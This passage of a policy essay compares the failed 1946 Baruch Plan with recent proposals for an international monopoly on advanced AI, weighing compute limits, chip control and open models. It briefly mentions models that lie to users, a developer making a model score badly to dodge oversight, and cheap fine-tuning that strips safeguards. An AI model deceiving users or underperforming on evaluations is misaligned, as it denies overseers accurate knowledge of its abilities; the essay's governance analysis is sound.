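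In March 1947 the Security Council asked the Commission for a second report, but OSTI considers the plan a dead letter by then. The Soviet Union proposed its own international control commission that June. In November 1948 the UN General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with the Soviet Union against. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarises that month's instructions to the Soviet delegation about a proposal to give countries quotas of atomic production. The Soviet Union considered quotas useless unless atomic weapons were banned first, so the order of the steps was still in dispute after more than two years.

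The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By then the United States had more than 100. In 1957, governments created an international atomic agency, the IAEA, with inspectors but without a monopoly.

### Rival explanations

One explanation is that Joseph Stalin was always going to build a bomb. He had started a crash programme in August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

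Soviet cables from late 1946 mostly support this. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes how the Soviet position on inspection changed. On 12 October Skobel'tsyn warned Molotov and Lavrentii Beria that the Soviet case looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out international control. He suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved the suggestion two days later.

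The timing suggests that Stalin and Molotov changed their position at least partly because the old one looked bad. Holloway concludes that they followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. The cables do not rule out some genuine interest in inspection, because they record what Stalin approved but little about his reasons.

Others blame American insincerity. The consultants seem to have believed in their plan, but Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the US administration had given up hope of international control and was negotiating only for propaganda. Historians largely conclude that Baruch's team preferred no deal to further concessions because it expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. Gromyko's recollection also fits this explanation, since he added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give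 up atomic weapons".

Baruch's terms may also have hurt the plan's chances. His stand on the veto irritated even friendly governments, and the early survey was an obvious problem for Moscow. But the original plan had much the same weakness, since it also put raw materials first and set no date for the end of American bomb-making. A more tactful delegate would still have faced the question that Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper, raised in its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan. Pravda concentrated on the stages and asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of them.

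The United States and the Soviet Union were also at odds over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and in February 1946 the American press reported that Soviet spies were seeking atomic secrets. Each new dispute made it riskier for either country to rely on the other's good faith.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan had more than enough causes to fail, and they doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved it. They can imagine it succeeding only if something much larger had been different. For example, Stalin might have died in 1945 and left more accommodating successors, or the two countries might have been equal in both atomic and conventional forces, which would have made an even trade easier to find.

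This seems right for the plans that were proposed, because the problem of stages remains even if Baruch was sincere and Gromyko was flexible. The episode is weaker evidence about international control in general. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that it is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one. They would rather learn from how people behaved during the talks than from the fact that the talks failed.

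### Lessons for another authority

The talks did show that a government can adopt a radical plan. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, had officially proposed to hand its most dangerous plants to an international agency. Zaidi and Dafoe credit the shock of the bomb and a sense that ordinary politics had failed after a terrible war. Prominent scientists also campaigned for international control. Anyone proposing a similar body today can't count on the same conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe note, for example, that the risks of AI may be harder to see before they do harm.

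Official support could also be shallow. Byrnes set up the committee behind the original plan partly to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. Some officials backed negotiations because the public favored them, and hoped to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. A plan backed only by idealists would probably not have become policy, but these officials had little reason to make concessions once the talks became difficult. Baruch gave up on international control soon after the Soviet Union rejected his terms.

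Secrecy did damage inside the American government as well as between the two countries. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His estimate relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium, so few people could challenge it. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing their case properly. Truman believed Groves, so he had much less reason to trade away the American monopoly than if he had expected to lose it in three years.

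Secrecy kept even military planners from knowing how many bombs the United States had. A January 1946 war plan called for 196, but the country had about seven at the end of that year. Zaidi and Dafoe note that secrecy can also help, because leaders in private talks can make offers that a nationalistic public would punish, as happened before President Nixon's opening to China.

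## Which proposals would give one body a monopoly on advanced AI?

Three proposals since 2023 would put the most advanced AI under a single international body. They are the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, and a project that the philosopher William MacAskill designed at the research organisation Forethought. All three are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. A campaign called the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI also wants a powerful global body, but it has put more thought into how to negotiate one than into what the body would do.

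### Monopoly by law and monopoly by lead

Emery‑Xu and colleagues classify ways of governing a technology by who governs it and whether they step in while the technology is under development, as it spreads, or once people use it. They place an international monopoly at the spreading stage because it determines how many actors have the technology. They add that a monopoly would also make development easier to limit, since a pause takes only one decision if there is only one developer.

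Emery‑Xu and colleagues see two ways an AI monopoly could arise. Governments could create one by taking control of the supply of advanced chips, perhaps while also keeping training methods secret. A monopoly could also develop by itself if the biggest developer keeps pulling ahead. For example, if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, other powers might see no hope of catching up and would need little policing. Nuclear technology had no strong tendency toward monopoly, so Emery‑Xu and colleagues think an AI monopoly might have an advantage over the 1946 plan in this respect.

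But a lead only discourages people who want to be first. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon might need only a modest AI system, and Emery‑Xu and colleagues concede that the world would then also need some form of global verification.

They also suggest that an international body might lack the means to dominate anyone, just as a scientific agency with atomic bombs would have no bombers or missiles to deliver them. This is less reassuring for AI, because an AI system can attack computer networks from the building it runs in.

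### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, argues that checking an AI system after it is built is too late, because its abilities may grow quickly during training. Someone must therefore monitor the training and be able to stop it. The paper concludes that this requires all such work to happen in one facility, with a moratorium everywhere else.

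The moratorium would apply to any training run above a set amount of compute, with a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP. Almost all AI companies work with cloud providers, which already track the size of training runs for business reasons. Member governments would order these providers to refuse any run above the limit, and would check that other members did the same. Later, member governments would keep a directory of AI chips, and withhold chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. This looked manageable in 2023, when one researcher estimated that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably about 30, could gather enough compute to train a leading model.

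Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis expected work outside MAGIC on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, to continue as before. They also suggested a second, lower threshold. National authorities would audit training runs between the two, and only runs above the upper one would be illegal. As better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train dangerous models, MAGIC would lower its limit.

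MAGIC would build advanced AI, but slowly. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of the time, and try to make equally capable ones that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would move on to slightly more capable models. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. According to the proposal itself, there is little evidence for these safer designs, and they would lose to ordinary ones in open competition. The moratorium would therefore also give safe but weaker designs a better chance, since nobody would be allowed to sell a stronger one.

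The research could also be dangerous. One way to make AI safer is to build a smaller model that is just as capable but easier to understand. But if the method leaked, others could use it to make the largest models much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from its own member states.

MAGIC's computers would have no connection to the internet. Staff would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored. They could go to prison for leaks and could not do similar AI work after they left. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, as evidence that secrets can last, since it employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The example is weak because the project kept its secret from the public but not from Soviet spies, and MAGIC would need to keep its secrets from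 rival governments.

The facility would be in a neutral country, possibly Singapore, whereas the 1946 plan would have spread facilities among countries to keep a strategic balance. A single site is easier to protect from theft, but every other government has to trust the host. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis also allow for a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure and harder to control.

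In return for accepting the moratorium, members would share the benefits, probably starting with scientific findings such as new medicines or improvements on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. Giving a finding to one more country costs almost nothing. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, members would share the profits too. The United States and China might lead the way, but any country could join. Only a small, carefully chosen staff, however, would see the most advanced research.

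The proposal gives much less detail about who would govern MAGIC. It does not describe a council or a voting rule, and it calls for a fair division of profits without giving a formula. It explicitly leaves open whether a moratorium is politically feasible and which laws would enforce it, though it does sketch a path in which the United States and a few other countries adopt national moratoriums and then turn them into a treaty.

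One precedent for MAGIC is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. But industry had another chemical to switch to. Emery‑Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. MAGIC's safe AI would presumably have to be the substitute, and governments would need to sign before that AI existed.

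*Taking control* (2023) combined MAGIC with a global cap on compute, arguing that this would let MAGIC's researchers study dangerous systems without being in a race. The MAGIC proposal said the aim was "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship", but Miotti has since put his effort into a ban. He now runs ControlAI, a nonprofit, and Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence* describes him as an advocate of banning AI that can outsmart and overpower humans. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

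A ban would keep MAGIC's moratorium without its laboratory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, relies on prohibition and verification. Governments would not have to agree on who runs the laboratory, but they would have no discoveries to share as a reward for joining. Other proposals would leave development with companies. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors want several companies in several countries to move slowly towards superintelligence under a verified agreement.

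### Forethought's international project

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) ranks the aims of such a project. Political feasibility comes first, followed by "at least a short-term monopoly" on developing AGI. The next aims are to prevent any single country from ending up in control of superintelligence, to benefit countries outside the project enough that they don't steal its models or race against it, and to avoid making major decisions permanent.

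The monopoly can be short because MacAskill mainly wants it for an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes extremely fast. A developer with no close rivals could then pause for a few months at a time, hold back military uses while speeding up others, and protect its model weights more easily. He would accept a legal monopoly or one that exists only in practice. Members would have to replace his draft treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

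MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites together. The founders of the AI version would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Any other country, including China, could join by buying a share. MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need wider support.

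The project would build AGI by hiring one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would make AI advance faster, at least at first, whereas MAGIC is meant to slow it down. MacAskill accepts the faster progress because a developer that is far ahead can stop without being overtaken. The project would also be enormously expensive. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade even without it.

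The design is not entirely consistent about what countries could still do outside the project. In the summary, members agree to ban all frontier training runs outside it. The draft treaty is looser and would let a member train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the project approved and could verify that the model was not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. That arrangement is closer to a licensing system than a monopoly. The threshold is also a thousand times higher than the one in MAGIC.

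The treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, so the project would rely on its lead and on economic pressure to maintain its monopoly. Non-members that refrained from large training runs and from attacking members would count as "in good standing" and receive a share of the profits, access to some of the models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

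China's absence might matter less than the Soviet Union's would have in 1946, since MacAskill needs the monopoly to last only through the dangerous period. But if China were six months behind when the intelligence explosion began, the project could pause for at most about six months in total before it lost its lead. The project's larger training runs are supposed to widen that gap, although the threat of falling further behind might make China try harder.

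MacAskill also tries to protect the other founders from the United States. Half the project's data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have a kill switch. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. This would protect stored copies, but a running model needs its weights in usable form, and half the machines would be in the US. If the US government seized those machines, the kill switches would have to work quickly.

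MacAskill acknowledges that an international project would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one and, with more countries involved, would probably find it harder to keep secrets. It might also fall behind its competitors or lose control of its AI through incompetence. Compared with well-regulated companies, it would concentrate power and might reduce innovation. A UN project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, whose absence could lead to a race or a conflict. MacAskill calls his proposed founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. He tentatively prefers his proposal to the alternatives, expects many of the details to be wrong, and does not currently plan to develop the idea further.

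### A monopoly on the chips

The International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), proposed in 2026, would control the hardware more directly. It would gather most of the world's frontier compute into a few secure sites, beginning with the biggest existing data centres and merging them over time. AI research above a compute threshold would be legal only at those sites. The threshold would fall as algorithms improved, so the monopoly would grow. Hatz found that other scholars had also turned to hardware because AI software is so hard to verify.

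MAGIC's threshold applies only to training, and the IOCCR's designer thinks this is no longer enough. A growing share of what AI can do comes from how people run a finished model, for example by running many copies at once or giving each one longer to reason. Even with the same AI, two countries could race to put it in charge of factories, ministries and armies, and the one that removed human oversight faster might win. The IOCCR would therefore also control most of the compute that runs advanced AI, and monitor everything those systems did in the outside world.

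States would use the IOCCR's models for approved purposes on chips it tracked, under quotas that took account of population and need. This resembles the 1946 plan to lease reactor fuel but would be more intrusive, because someone monitoring a government's use of AI might learn about its economic plans, diplomacy and police, whereas an inspector at a research reactor learns about the reactor.

The IOCCR would develop advanced AI but could use it only for a few purposes, mainly to make safer AI and to strengthen defences against dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would at first be governed much like the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries under one High Authority in 1952. The executive would be strong enough to act quickly. Member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, a parliament could dismiss them, and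 a large enough minority of states could force a pause in AI development.

Members would also hold remote off-switches for the chips. As a last resort, a country with suitable missiles could destroy a site, so the sites would be far from cities. Emery‑Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that a monopoly could keep its equipment somewhere vulnerable so that any major power could stop it. The 1946 plan relied on the power to seize sites. The power to destroy them may be easier to balance, since a country doesn't need a data centre of its own to have it. But a government could use that power by mistake, or because it was losing an argument inside the organisation.

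As conditions settled, the IOCCR would return more of the compute to states and become mostly a monitor, so this monopoly might be temporary too. The designer does not claim to know how to get states to join, overcome resistance from companies, or make so much central power safe, but hopes that France, Britain or the European Union would press the United States and China to take part, partly by warning them of escalating action if they developed advanced AI alone. The designer is also unsure whether the approach as a whole would do more good than harm.

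### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI borrows the ambition of the 1946 Baruch Plan more than its design. The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* calls for a bold global organisation for AI and cites the Baruch Plan as its inspiration. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, from which the coalition grew, proposes that the organisation be federal and democratic and include a state-of-the-art AI laboratory.

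A laboratory has a monopoly only if nobody else may do the same work. Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, expects the treaty to contain extremely strict bans, but does not say which systems they would cover or whether the organisation would be exempt. He concentrates on how to write the treaty. Because he thinks ordinary treaty negotiations would certainly fail, he proposes a constituent assembly with a time limit, like the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787. The United States, China and other powerful states would get a larger say and more of the wealth from AI than other countries.

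An assembly might have eased tensions in 1946, but the United States and the Soviet Union would still have quarreled over who should go first.

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has since changed its approach. In January 2025 Guerreschi wrote that the world could not rely on the United States and China to define the treaty, but later described a campaign to persuade about a dozen people who might get President Trump to lead a treaty jointly with China. The coalition is small for such a task. It has ten member organisations and more than 40 advisers, and reported having raised $70,000 in total.

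### Which proposals follow the 1946 model

| Proposal | What only the body may do | Does it build advanced AI? | Who governs | What others may do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Train models above a compute limit | Yes, slowly and at one site | Member states, by a method not yet chosen | Build narrow AI and smaller models | Political feasibility, enforcement laws, voting |
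| Forethought's project | Train frontier models, unless it approves an exception | Yes, through companies | Nine founders and later members, with a US majority | Members: smaller models. Outsiders: anything, but they may lose trade | Chinese participation, many details |
| IOCCR | Do AI research above a compute limit and hold most frontier compute | Yes, at a few sites | A strong executive with checks by member states | Use its models for approved purposes | How to win over states and companies |
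| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | Not yet defined | Probably, since it would have a laboratory | A federal body that an assembly would design | Not yet defined | Most of the design |

The IOCCR comes closest to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, because it would hold the scarce material, do the dangerous work itself, and supply everyone else with a supervised version of the product. Its designer, however, models its governance on the European Coal and Steel Community.

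Like the 1946 plan, MAGIC has a "red light" rule, under which any very large training run outside the facility would be a violation, whatever its purpose. But the 1946 Authority was supposed to own the uranium, whereas MAGIC would leave the chips with companies and governments and rely on its members to track them. MAGIC's members would therefore be doing the kind of policing that the 1946 consultants had hoped to reduce.

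Forethought's project partly resembles the Authority. It would spread its data centres over several countries, much as the Authority would have spread its plants, but it could approve frontier training elsewhere and would have no legal power over outsiders. It may avoid some of the dispute over who goes first, because the United States would keep half the data centres and most of the votes. But China might object much as the Soviet Union did, since under MacAskill's proposal it would be asked to stop training frontier models while an American-led group trained larger ones.

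## Can dangerous AI be marked off from safe AI?

An authority could separate dangerous AI from safe AI today by limiting training compute. But it would have to keep lowering the limit, and no limit would control the models people have already downloaded. The 1946 consultants had an easier task, because every bomb needed uranium, which nobody could copy. An AI system depends on chips, data centres, weights, algorithms and skilled people, and an authority could own some of these much more easily than others.

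### What could play the part of uranium?

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file, and very few factories can make the best ones. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a popular Nvidia chip, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at that point, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

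If the authority owned those factories, it could decide who got new chips, but existing chips would keep working. It would have to buy or register those too, and some would be hard to trace. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before the US Justice Department broke it up in 2025. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,000 each, so the network may have moved around 5,000 chips.

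Chips also do far more ordinary work than uranium did in 1946. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of those in operation. If an authority took only these companies' chips, millions would remain outside its control. To take every AI chip, it would have to run much of the computer industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides developers' compute between research, training and running finished models, but the same chip can do all three, so the authority would also have to monitor how people used the chips.

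Data centres are easier to see, though a few dozen chips in an office building are much less conspicuous. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes. An authority that owned the large data centres would control both the biggest training runs and most mass use. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%, so the United States would do most of the handing over, as it would have in 1946.

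The authority would have the most direct control over a dangerous model if it held the only copy of the weights, but a single leak would end that control. Free programs now let people run slimmed-down versions of many models on home computers.

Algorithms are the least like uranium, because anyone who reads about a method can use it. The most valuable ones are already public. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older network design to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. An authority could keep its own discoveries secret or restrict new research, but it couldn't recall the Transformer. Training data can also be copied, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the recent efficiency gains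 may have come from better data.

Skilled people are scarce and take years to train, but they teach one another and take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. An authority could hire them but not own them. Their number is also growing quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. AI companies report that their AI systems now speed up their research. The more of this work AI can do, the less an authority would gain from controlling people, and the more it would need to control the chips.

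### Three ways to draw the line

Most proposals draw the line at an amount of training compute, because a developer can calculate it before a run begins and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require safeguards for runs between 10^21 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues would ban training above the same limit and require approval and monitoring down to 10^22. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, rather than a ban, above a higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous capability, so they chose a low limit.

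The compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. A limit on training compute set between the two would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, the more capable model.

A model can also gain abilities after training. Its users can write better instructions, connect it to other software, or let it work on a problem for longer, and none of this adds to the training total. They can also train it a little more, which adds a negligible amount to the total. Gomes cites an experiment in which training on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised the safeguards on a commercial model.

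An authority could instead test models and take control of any that showed a dangerous ability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. This measures the danger more directly, but the authority can test a model only after someone has built it. Another drawback is that scores often depend heavily on the instructions, supporting software and compute available during the test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give this warning in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. A model that falls below the danger threshold today might exceed it next year if someone connects it to better tools.

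An overall score can also hide a particular strength. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that some of Anthropic's models did better on a coding test than their overall scores predicted and worse on a test involving images. An authority worried about cyberattacks would care more about the coding result. Developers normally want high scores, but a developer that wanted to keep its model out of the authority's control would have a reason to make it score badly.

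The line could also depend on the type of system. MAGIC would exempt narrow systems, and Miotti's treaty would ban human-level AI and superintelligence however little compute they used. Such a rule would be easy for the public to understand, but narrow systems can be dangerous too. One drug company's system, for example, proposed toxic molecules. Miotti also defines human-level AI by its performance on a wide variety of intellectual tasks, so an inspector would have to test a system to determine its type. The authority could go by what the developer intended to build, but inspectors would then be judging motives again, which the 1946 plan was designed to avoid.

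An authority would probably combine these methods. The European Commission already identifies general-purpose models partly by compute, above 10^23 FLOP, and partly by whether they can generate language, images or video. An authority might use compute to decide which training runs to reserve for itself, use tests to decide which finished models others may have, and exempt some types of model. It would still depend on compute for any decision made before a model exists, so it matters how long a compute limit stays useful.

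### How quickly a compute limit wears out

Suppose a catastrophic capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, or 4 × 10^14 if a training run uses 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time. Training the capability in ninety days would therefore take about 32,000 chips.

As methods and data improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If the amount they need falls to a third each year, then after three years they need 1/27 as much, which about 1,200 chips could supply. The table repeats the calculation for faster rates, assuming the same 90 days and 40% use, and a price of $31,000 a chip.

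| Yearly gain in efficiency | Total gain after three years | Compute then needed | H100 chips | Cost of the chips | Time until a 10^24 limit misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $1 billion | Never |
| 3 times | 27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | $37 million | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 216 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | $4.7 million | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 4,096 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 8 | $250,000 | 1.7 years |

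The slowest gain, 3 times a year, comes from an older study of language models built between 2012 and 2023. The middle figure is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues. The fastest, 16 times a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work. It looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and measures how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls, which is the rate that matters for a monopoly. The figure of 16 is the median result, and another way of averaging the same data gives about 60.

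If the compute needed for the run fell by a factor of 3 each year, the authority would still be looking for a small data centre after three years, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP would still cover the run. At a factor of 6, the run would need only 150 chips and would be legal. At a factor of 16, it would need eight chips, fewer than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites. A developer willing to spend a year on the run instead of 90 days would need a quarter as many chips in each case. The smuggling network's 5,000 chips would be too few for the run today but enough after three years at any of these rates.

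The rates of improvement are very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues give a range from a factor of 1 a year, which would mean no improvement, to a factor of 50. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* estimates about 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. A critic objected that two unusually inefficient models had driven MIRI's results, but the median was still 16 without them, and the critic withdrew the objection and agreed that 3 was too low. However, the same method gave factors from 2 to almost 30,000 a year for different levels of capability, so any single figure is hard to trust.

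Others find slower progress. Tadepalli combines four estimates and gets a gain of about 2.5 times a year. Most of the four measure training efficiency, but the most relevant one is based on the cost of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects the claim that training efficiency has grown exponentially, and cites a recent small model that matches GPT-2, from 2019, at 1/600 of the cost. Over roughly seven years, that is also about 2.5 times a year, and part of that gain comes from cheaper chips.

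Small projects may benefit less than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues found that all the innovations they tested, combined, reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about eight at the smallest scales, but by a factor of thousands when they projected the results to frontier scale. If future innovations follow this pattern, the largest gains will go to people who already have a lot of compute. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP and the projection runs to 10^23.

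A monopoly might also slow outsiders trying to catch up. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. If the authority kept its best models private, outsiders would have to distill weaker ones.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that an intelligence explosion could quickly make controls insufficient, even if they were adequate at first. Such an explosion might not need any more chips or staff, and it happens in 49% of the simulations in Tadepalli's model. Tadepalli cautions, however, that this figure is not a probability and that the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

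Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, partly to stop better algorithms from undermining the limit. In the example, a ban that cut the yearly efficiency gain from 16-fold to 3-fold would leave a developer needing 1,200 chips after three years instead of eight chips. Tadepalli also thinks that a government trying to slow AI should concentrate on efficiency, because efficiency is probably the tighter constraint on runaway progress. But a ban on efficiency research would be hard to keep narrow, because cleaning up training data and much ordinary engineering also save compute. The ban would also prevent safe AI from getting cheaper.

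### Models that people already have

Miotti's treaty would forbid anyone to build, possess or use a system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. When Miotti wrote it in 2023, most such systems were private models held by a few companies. Since then, the Chinese company DeepSeek has released the weights of R1, and OpenAI has released those of gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Under Miotti's original limit, everyone with a copy of either model would have to delete it, and inspectors could not confirm that everyone had.

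The authority could exempt existing models and try to stop the next ones, but it wouldn't have long. Epoch AI noted in 2026 that DeepSeek's R1 seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, a leading private model, within months and with less training compute. That is only one case, and R1 may not have matched o1 at everything. Scher and colleagues guess that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If open models generally follow this closely, an authority that discovers a dangerous ability in a private model would have perhaps half a year to extend its monopoly before anyone could download a model with the same ability.

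Small open models are also spreading. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than two million by 2025. In February 2026 the Qwen3.5 family included small models with official instructions for running them locally. Most small open models are presumably harmless, but anyone can use them as a starting point for further training, which takes far less compute than any compute limit allows.

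Gomes opposes simply restricting open models, because people who lose access to them may turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips or unmonitored computers. In a 2025 survey of cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisation knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools it had banned. Restrictions would also hurt poorer countries most. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, so many others can run advanced AI themselves only by downloading a model. Gomes would rather build controls into chips to verify what a chip was running and limit unapproved work. Such controls could apply to copied models, which a training limit can't, but the millions of chips already in use don't have them.

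### How AI differs from atomic energy

In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe listed seven ways in which AI differs from early atomic energy. Some of those differences have since changed.

| Subject | The difference in 2021 | The position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | States ran atomic energy, while companies lead in AI | Still true, and five companies own most of the compute |
| Secrecy | Atomic research was secret, while AI research was mostly public | Leading companies often hide their weights and training compute, but others publish weights |
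| Spread and economic value | Atomic energy had few sites and uncertain value, while AI was already in wide use and easier to enter | Running a model is easier still, but training a frontier model takes far more compute |
| Recognising the danger | Anyone could understand a bomb, while AI accidents seemed subtle or fantastic | Researchers have documented models that lie to users, but no AI disaster compares with Hiroshima |
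| Making it safe | Bombs and reactors do not learn or adapt | A few training examples can still remove a model's safeguards |
| Verification | Atomic supplies were easier to control without disrupting industry | Chips offer a similar point of control, but most of them do other work |
| Strategic value | More bombs add little once a country can retaliate after any attack | AI still has no obvious point at which more stops helping |

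The last difference makes the line between dangerous and safe AI especially hard to maintain. A country with enough bombs to deter an attack can accept a limit on further ones, but a country just below an AI limit might always gain something by crossing it.

Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that today's great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had, and that their interests conflicted less. This should make it easier to agree on the line between dangerous and safe AI. But the United States now restricts chip exports to China, and if smugglers evade these controls, each government has less reason to believe the other's count of its chips.

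Supporters of strict control reply that frontier training still needs large amounts of specialised hardware in a few places. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so the frontier gets harder to reach even as old capabilities get cheaper. Scher and colleagues consider their limits practical to verify because the chips are expensive and frontier developers need thousands of them.

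This is a good reply if the main danger is superintelligence and reaching it takes more compute than anyone outside the authority can assemble. It is weaker for dangers that arise at a fixed level of ability, such as help with making a biological weapon. Epoch AI describes the worry that soon after frontier models can help beginners make one, beginners will have enough compute to train such models themselves. The authority could use the time in between to prepare vaccines and other defences, but it couldn't keep the capability to itself for long.

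Five companies own most of the chips, but this is also less of a barrier than it sounds, because training a dangerous model doesn't require most of them. The 32,000 chips in the example are 0.16% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

### Who would redraw the line?

The 1946 consultants expected their line to move, but an AI authority would have to move its line much more often. Miotti's draft would have member states review the limit at least once a year in Geneva and make a new agency responsible for adjusting it, but it doesn't specify whose decision prevails if they disagree. Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge, at first just the United States and China, because fewer parties can agree on changes faster. The two countries with the most advanced AI would then set the limit for everyone else.

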